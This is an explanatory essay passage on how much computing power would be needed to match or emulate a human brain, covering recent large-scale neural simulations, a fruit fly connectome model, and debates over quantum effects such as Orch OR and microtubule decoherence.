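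*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the review, describes two attempts to estimate the brain's computing power from its capacity for communication. Christiano judged that the brain communicates no better than a V100 GPU, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts estimated how many links signals in the brain cross per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second, and at that ratio the brain would perform between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

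The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, mainly because they use different machines as the standard. Engineers design supercomputers for scientific calculations, which need a lot of arithmetic, but there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to have the same proportion of arithmetic. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and hoped mainly to encourage further work.

### The argument from noise

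A program does not have to get a detail right if the brain works equally well however that detail turns out. Much of what happens in a brain is random at small scales. The chance that a spike reaching a synapse releases any signalling chemical ranges from less than 10% to more than 90%, depending on the synapse. The random opening and closing of ion channels can shift the timing of a spike by milliseconds. The neuroscientist Christof Koch doubted that a neuron's voltage could have more than about 100 distinguishable levels, which 7 bits can record.

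In a simulation that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2007, changing one spike among millions reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real brains have stray spikes all the time and go on working, so the exact pattern of spikes presumably doesn't matter much. Sandberg has argued more generally that a brain whose functioning depended on microscopic details would behave erratically.

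Noise in the brain is a good reason to think that matching human abilities does not require tracking single molecules, as the roadmap's 10^43 FLOP/s would allow, but it is much harder to turn into a number. Carlsmith reports that several experts suggested using noise to set an upper limit on the computing needed, but he did not know how to calculate one and did not try. Noise limits how precisely a program needs to track each quantity and how short its time steps need to be, which might reduce the computing needed by a factor of ten or a hundred. It doesn't reduce the number of quantities to track, which would still include the states of perhaps 10^15 synapses.

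The brain as a whole can also be more precise than the noise in single cells suggests. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other, although a spike lasts about a hundred times as long. Some of what looks like noise is information that the experimenter did not know about. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex respond differently to the same picture partly because the animal is moving differently.

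### Where the experts disagree

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that integrate-and-fire neurons or something similar would be enough. Eric Jonas thought dendrites might require from ten to 100,000 times as much computing as a model that just adds up inputs. Erik De Schutter said that many common simplifications have no solid scientific foundation and are just the way the field does things. Larson thought it unlikely that very simple neurons would be enough, and preferred to plan for the worst case.

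Experts disagree largely because they put the burden of proof in different places. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Experiments can't yet settle the disagreement, because nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and nobody knows what task most circuits perform.

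Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he interviewed probably leaned towards lower figures, since he found them partly through recommendations and personal connections. He relies on their judgement at several points. For example, his case that electrical synapses add little rests mainly on his impression that neuroscientists consider them minor.

His principle that only signals between cells matter is sound if the goal is to match the brain's performance on tasks, but his list of signals may be incomplete. A slow change inside a cell also matters once it affects a later signal. Tracking such changes at every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, even at one operation per update.

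The learning rules are also unproven, since nobody has put one into a brain-like network and shown that it learns as well as a person. The backward step that trains AI systems does work, but neuroscientists disagree about whether brains use anything like it, and AI systems generally need much more data than people do. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. The brain has far more channels than synapses, so reproducing those adjustments could take far more computing. These doubts weaken a low estimate for emulation more than a low estimate for matching human abilities, because a machine that only has to match those abilities could use a different learning rule.

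Newer papers have not resolved this. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) measures a civilisation's computing capacity in human brains, assuming that each brain processes 10^16 FLOP/s, with a range from 10^15 to 10^17. He takes these figures from earlier work, including Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, whose estimates extend far higher, and adds no new evidence for them. Sharma also concludes that the brain does far more computing per joule than current AI hardware. But he calculates the brain's efficiency by dividing the same assumed range by 20 watts, so this isn't an independent check on the range.

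Sharma describes the brain unit as a rough yardstick and says that 10^16 FLOP/s of digital computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. Carlsmith similarly limits his estimate to the computing needed to match the abilities of a generic brain. He leaves out consciousness and whether a machine would be the same person as someone whose brain it copied. None of his four methods measures how much extra detail a particular person's memories would require.

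## What brain-scale simulations have cost in practice

Three recent simulations show how much computing brain models have used in practice. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion point neurons, as many neurons as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation that covered only a mouse's cortex but divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. It ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, also simulated 86 billion point neurons, but with twice as many synapses as Lu's team, on a new Chinese supercomputer called LineShine.

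| | Lu's Digital Brain, 2024 | Mouse cortex, 2025 | CerebroSim, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | Integrate-and-fire | Hundreds of compartments | Integrate-and-fire |
| Hardware | 14,012 GPUs | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |
| FLOP/s | About 10^17 available | 7.31 × 10^15 sustained | 2.444 × 10^16 sustained |
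| Times slower than real time | 65 to 119 | 32 | Unknown |

A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. A sustained rate is the number of arithmetic operations a program actually performs each second, which can be far below the hardware's peak.

### A human-sized network of simple neurons

Lu's team at Fudan University based the model on MRI scans of one of the authors. The scans divide the brain into small blocks called voxels. The team gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and used the scanned nerve fibres to estimate how likely neurons in one voxel are to connect to neurons in another. The individual connections are random. Cortical neurons receive 1,000 inputs on average and cerebellar neurons 100. (Those averages come to about 24 trillion synapses, half the total that the paper reports.)

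With neurons firing seven times a second on average, the GPUs took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. At 30 spikes per second, they took 118.8 seconds. The simulation took less than twice as long with four times as many spikes, so much of the time must go on work that doesn't depend on spikes. At a more realistic one spike per second, the simulation would probably still be about 50 times slower than real time. Schons reports that the model ran for about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th speed, which would take ten hours.

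This was still a large advance. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on the Fudan project, lists a run on Japan's K computer that took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of a network with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. Lu's team simulated four times as many synapses in about a fortieth of the time. Between those two runs, in 2022, researchers used Fugaku to simulate 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, according to RIKEN, which helped develop the machine.

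In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary published alongside Lu's paper, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the run used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine, which can do 10^18. That is 10^17 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^12 per GPU. This is about the most such a chip can do, so the figure is probably the hardware's peak rather than the rate the program sustained. Since the model had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, Wang and Aimone conclude that today's largest computers are "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse.

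Brain-scale simulations have been run, but not in real time. Running Lu's model in real time, 65 times faster than its best speed, would take hardware capable of 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, even if the work divided perfectly among more GPUs. Including every synapse would take ten times that. Speed matters for the medical uses that Wang and Aimone have in mind, because many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. At Lu's best speed, simulating one month would take more than five years.

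The simulation needs far less arithmetic than its hardware can perform. In every millisecond of simulated time, the program has to update each neuron's voltage, four kinds of synaptic current and a random input. If that takes 50 operations per neuron, 86 billion neurons need 4.3 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. At seven spikes per second, the synapses add about 3 × 10^14 events, so the total is around 5 × 10^15. In 65 seconds, the GPUs could have done more than a thousand times as many operations.

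Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second is therefore probably enough arithmetic for a model this simple, but a machine with ten times that speed still ran it 65 times slower than real time.

### Scaling up the mouse cortex

The mouse model has 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the data on cell types and connections. The institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds, and that it is not uncommon for such detailed models to run thousands of times slower than real time. Feng and colleagues quote an estimated sustained rate of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

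A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as the model. Scaling the sustained rate by that ratio gives

7.31 × 10^15 × (8.6 × 10^10 ÷ 9 × 10^6) ≈ 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Scaling by synapses instead, with 10^14 for the human brain, gives

7.31 × 10^15 × (10^14 ÷ 2.6 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Both figures are for a simulation that runs 32 times slower than the brain. Running it in real time would take 32 times as much computing, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s when scaled by the number of neurons and 9 × 10^20 when scaled by the number of synapses. That is 90 to 220 times Kurzweil's estimate for copying a particular person, and close to the 10^21 estimated from operation counts for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with 10,000 compartments each.

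These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Scaling by neurons treats the cerebellum's tiny granule cells like cortical neurons, and counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would lower the total to 4 × 10^20. Scaling by synapses uses the bottom of the usual range, and 10^15 synapses would raise the total to 9 × 10^21. Human cortical neurons also have larger dendrites than mouse ones and would need more compartments. The calculation also assumes that a network thousands of times larger would run just as efficiently, although the traffic between nodes would probably grow faster than the number of neurons.

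A bigger problem is that the run may have done far more arithmetic than the neurons require. It used about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron for each simulated second. At the standard count for Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a neuron with 300 compartments should need about 3.6 × 10^8, some 70 times fewer. Shorter time steps and updates to every synapse at every step could explain part of the gap. So could vector instructions, which process many numbers at once and waste operations when some of the slots are empty. A more efficient program might greatly reduce the figure for a human brain. The Branch-ELM, the compact imitation of a rat neuron, needs about 1,600 times fewer operations per cell than the mouse run used.

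But the simulation leaves out some biology, and including it would take more computing. According to the website of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, the neurons use a "Perisomatic model". In models of this type, only the area around the cell body has active ion channels, and the dendrites carry signals passively. The hundreds of compartments therefore do not produce the dendritic spikes that critics of Kurzweil emphasise. The model also leaves out learning and neuromodulators.

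Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But that is about 670 times as many neurons as the mouse model has, so if each neuron took as much work, one second of brain activity would take about six hours to simulate.

### Why memory and communication run out before arithmetic

CerebroSim shows how little of a supercomputer's arithmetic a network of simple neurons can use. Each LineShine node has a peak of 1.206 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the 18,432 nodes in the run had a combined peak of

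18,432 × 1.206 × 10^14 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The program sustained 2.444 × 10^16 operations per second, or 1.1% of peak speed. About 200 nodes running at peak speed could have done the same arithmetic, but the model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, which together have about 2.7 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

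CerebroSim's speed relative to a brain is unknown because the paper does not report how much brain activity it simulated. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, which would be 290 times slower than real time if it simulated 10 seconds of activity and 29 times slower if it simulated 100.

The arithmetic units sit mostly idle because delivering a spike takes almost no arithmetic. The program looks up which neuron the synapse connects to and how strong the synapse is, then does one addition. Suppose the lookup reads eight bytes. A LineShine node can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second from its fastest memory. In the time it takes to read eight bytes, it could do about 120 operations, so doing only one uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. The actual figure of 1.1% is close to this partly by coincidence, because updating the neurons takes more arithmetic per byte, while much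 of the data may sit in slower memory. The addresses are also scattered, since one neuron's targets can be anywhere in the model, and computers read scattered data much less efficiently than data stored in order.

Sending spikes between nodes has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues found that the average message was 357 bytes, while the links between nodes work best with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent singly, messages that small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Each of the program's processes also had to send spikes to an average of about 19,000 others. CerebroSim bundles messages going the same way. Because a real spike takes time to travel along an axon, the program can also send spikes before they are due, whenever a link is free. These techniques made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication methods.

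Newer hardware helps less than its peak arithmetic speed suggests. At the growth rates that Zanichelli and colleagues report, peak arithmetic speed increases about 240-fold in ten years, but the speed of reading memory increases only about tenfold and the speed of links between chips about fivefold. A simulation limited by data movement benefits mostly from the improvements in memory and links. Schons estimates that even with the simplest neurons, a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs and a human brain 20,000, and that the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

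Memory also limited Lu's run. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, say each synapse typically takes at least 32 bits, or four bytes. At that rate, the run's 47.8 trillion synapses would take 191 of the 224 terabytes of memory on its 14,012 GPUs. In a preprint of their paper on the run, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) say that limited bandwidth to memory and between machines kept them from reaching a biologically realistic scale. For example, their simulated neurons averaged up to 1,000 synapses each, while real neurons can have 10,000.

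Knight and Nowotny get around the memory limit by not storing the synapses. If a program connects neurons at random, it can restart its random number generator from the same seed each time a neuron fires and produce the same list of connections again. In a test on about 0.8% of the brain's regions, CerebroSim's version of this method cut memory use to 22% of the original. It required more arithmetic, but the machine had spare capacity for that.

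An emulation could not use this saving, which works only if the synapses never change and their pattern comes from a formula. CerebroSim's synapses meet both conditions. Feng and colleagues left out learning because, they said, there is too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. A person's synapses reflect their experience, so an emulation would have to store each one and update it as the person learned.

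The mouse run is a partial exception to this pattern. Each of Fugaku's nodes has 32 gigabytes of memory and simulated only about 62 neurons, so memory capacity can't have been the limit. A neuron with hundreds of compartments needs a lot of arithmetic for every spike it sends. Wang and Aimone expect that adding dendrites and learning may eventually make neurons take more computing than synapses. But even the mouse run sustained less than 2% of the speed that Fugaku reaches on a standard benchmark, so a simulation may need a machine with 50 times the nominal speed that its arithmetic alone would suggest.

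### Do the simulated brains behave like brains?

Lu's team compared the model with functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. In the resting state, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. The program kept adjusting the strengths of the synapses to make the model follow the recording, so this correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The comparison is also very coarse. Each cortical voxel represents about 830,000 neurons, and the scanner took one reading every 0.8 seconds, so the signals could match even if almost every neuron fired at the wrong time.

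The team did the fitting on a smaller network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks with the same settings gave highly consistent signals. This test therefore can't show whether a model needs 86 billion neurons or 200 million.

In a second, harder experiment, the author whose brain the model represents looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The team worked out what input would reproduce the recorded activity in the primary visual area, fed it into the model, and let activity spread with the other settings unchanged. The correlation between simulated and recorded activity was about 0.98 in the visual area, where the team had fitted the input, but averaged 0.52 across the brain. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with the real ones at 0.575. The model evidently captures something about how activity spreads through that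 brain, though the predicted ratings also relied on a statistical model trained on the person's own scans.

The simulation's errors tend to grow over time. After one second, voltages calculated with time steps of one millisecond differed by about 5% from those calculated with steps a thousand times shorter. Lu and colleagues considered this error acceptable for matching scans 0.8 seconds apart. An emulation that had to run for years might need shorter steps, and so more computing, unless the errors stayed within the brain's own noise.

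The other two runs provide less evidence about whether the models are right. Feng and colleagues show that a sample of 5,638 neurons fires more irregularly in an epileptic version of the model than in a healthy one, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between spiking simulations and functional MRI. Arkhipov described the mouse result as a demonstration of technical feasibility, and cautioned that a model can run well on a supercomputer and still leave things out or get the biology wrong.

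All three models fall short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation. Their criteria include an accurate map of the connections, neurons with compartments, synapses that can grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, and most of a body. The mouse model has neurons with compartments, while Lu's model and CerebroSim meet none of these five criteria. The runs therefore measure how much computing certain kinds of model need, but they don't show which of those kinds, if any, would be enough to emulate a brain.

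### Fruit flies

The fruit fly is a better test of how much detail is enough, because researchers have mapped the connections of its entire brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu, also a co-author of Zanichelli's report, and colleagues published a model that uses the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons. According to Schons, each simulated neuron's firing rate depends on its inputs, the strengths of its connections, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. The researchers sent artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread.

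The model's firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and it reproduced the activity behind single acts of feeding and grooming. It did this without detailed dendrites, neuropeptides or microtubules. For these behaviours, an accurate wiring map seems to matter more than detailed neurons, which supports the view that simple models can reproduce much of what a brain does.

The support is limited because feeding and grooming are largely innate, so one would expect a fixed circuit to produce them. The researchers also silenced most of the simulated brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response. The model doesn't fly, court or socialise, and it can't learn. A real fly can learn to avoid a smell that has been paired with an electric shock, but the model's connections never change, so the same experience would leave no lasting trace in it, however fast the computer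 is.

A gaming computer can supply the computing power the fly model needs. Even at ten million operations per second for each neuron, the top of Schons's range for simple ones, the whole fly brain needs only 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Schons thinks the main obstacle is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how quickly a cell recovers after firing or how its synapses change with use.

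The computing requirement could still be high, because the missing data might show that simulating a fly neuron accurately takes much more arithmetic than the present model uses. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of fruit fly and larval zebrafish brains could take three to eight years. Researchers could then simplify a working emulation step by step, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, and measure how far they can reduce its computing before the simulated animal stops behaving and learning like a fly or a fish.

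## Whether a quantum computer would be needed

All of these simulations ran on ordinary computers. Some critics think that no ordinary computer, however fast, could emulate a brain, because brains depend on quantum physics. That can mean three things: that quantum physics underlies the brain's chemistry, that the brain performs quantum computation, or that the brain uses physics no computer of any kind can calculate. A quantum computer would be the right machine only if the brain performs quantum computation.

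### Quantum chemistry in an ordinary program

Nobody disputes that the brain's chemistry is quantum. So is the chemistry of a table, and quantum physics also explains how electrons move through the transistors of an ordinary computer. Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, compare the brain to a bird's wing. Only quantum theory explains why the atoms in a feather stick together, but an account of flight needs only the wing's shape, stiffness and strength. (One of the paper's authors is Thagard, who had criticised Kurzweil for leaving out the brain's molecules.)

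Quantum physics determines how readily an ion channel changes shape, but the Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron needs only the rates at which channels open and close, which experimenters can measure. If the random opening of a particular channel matters, a simulation can reproduce it by drawing a random number.

### Why quantum computation would be hard to imitate

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both. Physicists describe this superposition with two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. The square of an amplitude's size is the probability of finding the corresponding value on measuring the qubit. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. A quantum algorithm is designed so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

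This works only while the qubits are coherent, meaning that their amplitudes can still cancel. If a passing molecule bounces off a qubit in one direction when it is 0 and another when it is 1, the molecule's path records the value, and the amplitudes can no longer cancel. Physicists call this decoherence. Afterwards the qubit behaves like an ordinary bit whose value is unknown, so a random number is enough to simulate it.

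Qubits can also be entangled, which means that no description of each one separately captures the state of the group. A full description then needs an amplitude for every combination of values. Two qubits have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), and n qubits have 2^n. For 50 qubits that is

2^50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^15 amplitudes.

Describing the state of 50 qubits can take 2^50 numbers, called amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, they would fill about 18 petabytes, nearly seven times the memory of the smallest machine that could hold CerebroSim's 86 billion neurons. Each additional qubit doubles the total, so 300 qubits need about 2 × 10^90 amplitudes, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

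If the brain relied on entangled groups of that size, none of the estimates in FLOP/s would apply to emulating it. But the groups would have to be large. If every neuron had its own isolated group of ten qubits, each group would take 1,024 amplitudes to describe, and all 86 billion groups would take about 9 × 10^13, which is fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Large groups also have compact descriptions if they are only weakly entangled.

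Quantum computation in the brain would matter much less for a machine that only has to match what people can do. Quantum computers are faster only at some problems. They have an enormous advantage in factoring large numbers and a smaller one in searching an unsorted list, where the number of steps falls to roughly its square root. Litt and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that brains factor large numbers quickly or do anything similarly hard. They also note that a method that scales better can be slower on problems of ordinary size. For example, a method that takes 9,000 × n^7 steps is slower than one that takes 2^n steps until n reaches 54.

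In *Can computers become conscious?*, the text of a 2016 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar point about NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. He sees no evidence that brains can solve these problems efficiently, and nobody has shown that quantum computers can either.

### The Penrose-Hameroff model

The best-known quantum theory of the brain, Penrose and Hameroff's "orchestrated objective reduction" (Orch OR), combines quantum computation with physics that no computer could calculate. Hameroff had already proposed that the tubulins in microtubules switch like the parts of an ordinary computer. In Orch OR, each tubulin can also be in a superposition of two shapes, and large numbers of entangled tubulins carry out a quantum computation.

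The computation ends when the superposition collapses and every tubulin takes a single shape. Penrose thinks gravity causes this. A mass in two places at once would curve space and time in two ways at once, which he considers unstable. The collapse comes after a time

t ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the separation of the mass. More tubulins mean a larger E_G and an earlier collapse. In a 2002 paper, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski give 500 milliseconds for a billion tubulins. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, Penrose and Hameroff originally chose 25 milliseconds, which takes 20 billion tubulins, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second.

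Penrose and Hameroff hold that each collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and that the shapes it leaves behind influence when neurons fire. They also hold that no computation can determine how the collapse turns out. A quantum computer follows standard quantum theory, which an ordinary computer can simulate if it has enough time and memory. If Orch OR is right, a quantum computer could therefore reproduce the quantum computation before the collapse but not the collapse itself, so it would not be enough to emulate a brain.

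Aaronson credits Penrose as almost the only AI sceptic to propose a physical property that would distinguish brains from all existing computers. But Aaronson sees no compelling reason to believe that any physical process can solve uncomputable problems. He also doesn't see how such a process would explain consciousness, since a device that solved uncomputable problems would seem just as robotic as an ordinary computer.

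### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Penrose's argument for uncomputable physics comes from mathematics. Suppose F is a set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G, G would be false, and F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

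Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that a formal system's Gödel sentence is true although the system cannot prove it, so the mathematician's understanding must go beyond the system. The same reasoning works for any formal system, so he concludes that no program can capture mathematical understanding.

The standard objection is that the mathematician has only shown that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To go further, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Consistency may seem obvious for the usual axioms of arithmetic, but it would be far from obvious for a program complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician does. Aaronson says he is very confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but has no idea about some stronger systems. He judges by trial and error, and a program could do the same. Alan Turing gave essentially this reply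 in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Gödel's theorem limits consistent systems, and people sometimes contradict themselves.

The objection shows that the argument is not a proof, but it does not show that everything in the brain is computable. When Penrose and Aaronson debated in 2016, according to Aaronson, Penrose argued from evolution instead. Penrose's argument was that a special procedure for producing mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger, so evolution must have given people a general capacity for understanding, which he says no algorithm can have. Aaronson answers that arguments that something "could not have evolved" have a poor record in biology. Even if Penrose is right about evolution, he has not shown that a general capacity for understanding cannot be an algorithm.

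### How long a superposition could last

Whether the brain could perform quantum computation depends partly on how long its parts can stay coherent. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimated that time for two cases.

In one, a neuron is in a superposition of firing and not firing. Tegmark calculated that about a million sodium ions enter a typical axon ten centimetres long when it fires. In the superposition, each of those ions is both inside and outside, roughly 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule at body temperature has a quantum wavelength of only 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision is enough to record which side an ion is on. If each ion has such a collision about every 10^-14 seconds, and a collision with any of the million is enough, the superposition lasts about

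10^-14 ÷ 10^6 = 10^-20 seconds.

A neuron takes at least 10^-4 seconds to fire, ten thousand trillion times longer than the estimated lifetime of a superposition of the neuron firing and not firing. Hagan and colleagues agree that such superpositions are unlikely, and Orch OR, a quantum theory of consciousness, does not need them.

Tegmark's other case is a kink that travels along a microtubule and reverses the electrical polarity of the tubulins it passes. He supposed that a kink was in two places at once, and estimated how soon a nearby ion would respond differently to the two positions:

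τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here τ is the coherence time, a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. N is the kink's charge in units of q, the charge of one electron, g is the constant in the law of electrical force, and s is the distance between the two positions. With N at about a thousand, and a and s both close to the microtubule's width of 24 nanometres, τ is about 10^-13 seconds. Neural events take 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds, and even a kink needs about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross a short microtubule.

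Tegmark added that a better-protected quantum system elsewhere in the brain could not make consciousness quantum, because the system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This is a weaker argument against quantum computation, because every quantum computer decoheres when someone reads out the answer and only has to stay coherent until then.

### The reply and its problems

Hagan and colleagues objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model, since Orch OR involves tubulins in two shapes, not kinks in two places. In his formula, they replaced the kink's charge with the much weaker electrical effect of a tubulin's dipole (its separated positive and negative charge), allowed for the way water weakens electrical forces, and reduced the separation s from 24 nanometres to about the width of an atomic nucleus. These changes raised the coherence time to between 10^-5 and 10^-4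 seconds. They then supposed that a gel of actin, another protein of the cell's skeleton, surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps ions ten times farther away. This assumption raised the coherence time to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds, long enough to affect neurons.

| What is in superposition | Estimate by | Coherence time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron, firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
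| A kink, in two places on a microtubule | Tegmark | 10^-13 |
| A tubulin, with nuclei separated by their own width | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| The same, with microtubules inside actin gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

Before the gel, the reply lengthens Tegmark's time by eight or nine orders of magnitude, and about seven of those come from the smaller s. The width of a nucleus matters in Penrose's theory because separating nuclei by that distance contributes most to the gravitational energy. But ions respond to electric charge, so what matters for decoherence is how far the tubulin's charges move. Hagan and colleagues themselves mention an assumption that a change of shape moves a tubulin's mass by about a tenth of the protein's radius, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. With that distance and their other values, the formula gives about 5 × 10^-9 seconds. Rosa and Faber,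 in *Quantum Models of Mind*, put Tegmark's much larger distances into the same formula and got about 10^-10 seconds. (Their summary table gives other values, so this figure is only a rough guide.)

Another problem is that the revised formula uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while Orch OR needs a billion or more in one shared superposition. If ions disturb each tubulin independently, and disturbing one is enough to spoil the superposition, then even if the superposition could last 10^-4 seconds with one tubulin, it would last only 10^-13 seconds with a billion.

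Ma and Wang report that since 2014 Penrose and Hameroff have also considered collapses after only 10^-7 seconds. Unless something protects the group of tubulins as a whole, the shorter time makes coherence only a little easier, because a faster collapse takes more tubulins, about 10^15 in this case. For the whole group to stay coherent for 10^-7 seconds, each tubulin would have to go undisturbed for an average of 10^8 seconds, or about three years, compared with about 16 years in the original version with a billion tubulins.

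Hagan and colleagues suggest two such protections. One is a steady supply of energy, which keeps a laser coherent at room temperature. But a few numbers can describe a laser beam, because its photons are in step, whereas a quantum computer has to preserve complicated entangled states. The other is error correction, with the spiral arrangement of tubulins serving as a code. Litt and colleagues consider this implausible. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping several copies, but an unknown qubit cannot be copied, and measuring it to check for errors destroys its superposition. Engineers get around this with elaborate codes that use entanglement, and nobody has shown how microtubules could implement one.

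One objection to Tegmark's method was that coherence lasts longer at higher temperatures in his formula, whereas experimenters cool quantum devices to preserve it. Rosa and Faber showed that the formula is an approximation that fails near absolute zero, where a different formula applies and colder systems do stay coherent longer. The objection therefore does not rule out using Tegmark's formula at body temperature. Rosa and Faber concluded that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but thought some other quantum process might still matter in the brain.

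Some quantum theories of mind do not depend on long coherence. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title, accepts that decoherence is strong and makes it part of the theory. It also explains that the theory's quantum effects are not the ones used in quantum computing.

Echternach (2026) points out in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* that nobody has directly measured the coherence time in an intact microtubule. Echternach, an independent researcher sympathetic to the quantum hypothesis, suggests that thin layers of water might shield microtubules. He cites an experiment in which water squeezed into channels 1.5 nanometres high weakened electrical forces in one direction about 13 times as much as ordinary water does. The channels were made of boron nitride and graphite, and it is unknown whether water beside a protein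 behaves the same way. If it does, adding this weakening to Tegmark's formula, which includes none, would give a coherence time of about 10^-10 seconds instead of 10^-13.

### Light from microtubules

Newer experiments have found quantum effects in microtubules, but these effects involve how microtubules absorb and emit light. Tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of the energy as light. When many tryptophans share the energy of one absorbed photon, they can release it faster than a single molecule would, an effect called superradiance. Faster release leaves less time for the energy to turn into heat, so more of it should come out as light.

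In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) tested this on purified protein from pig brains at room temperature. They measured the share of absorbed photons that tryptophan re-emits.

| Sample | Ultraviolet light at 280 nanometres | Ultraviolet light at 295 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan in solution | 12.4% | 11.4% |
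| Separate tubulins | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

The rise from tubulins to microtubules is good evidence that assembly changes how tryptophan emits light. Superradiance would explain the rise, but the researchers did not measure how quickly the light came out, which would have tested for superradiance more directly. Microtubules also scatter light, and the correction for this is uncertain, so the 17.6% is the midpoint of a range from 15.7% to 19.5%.

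The much larger effects in the paper come from simulations. In a model of a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps organise the cell, the brightest state released light about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan. Adding disorder comparable to the effect of room temperature reduced this to about 20 times.

These results concern quantum effects, not quantum computation. An ordinary computer could simulate even the largest centriole model, which had 112,320 tryptophans, because they shared only one packet of energy. Describing that state takes one amplitude for each place the energy could be, so 112,320 amplitudes rather than 2^112,320. It is also unclear where the light would come from inside a skull. Living cells do emit extremely faint ultraviolet light, but Babcock and colleagues say its connection to tryptophan networks is far from clear.

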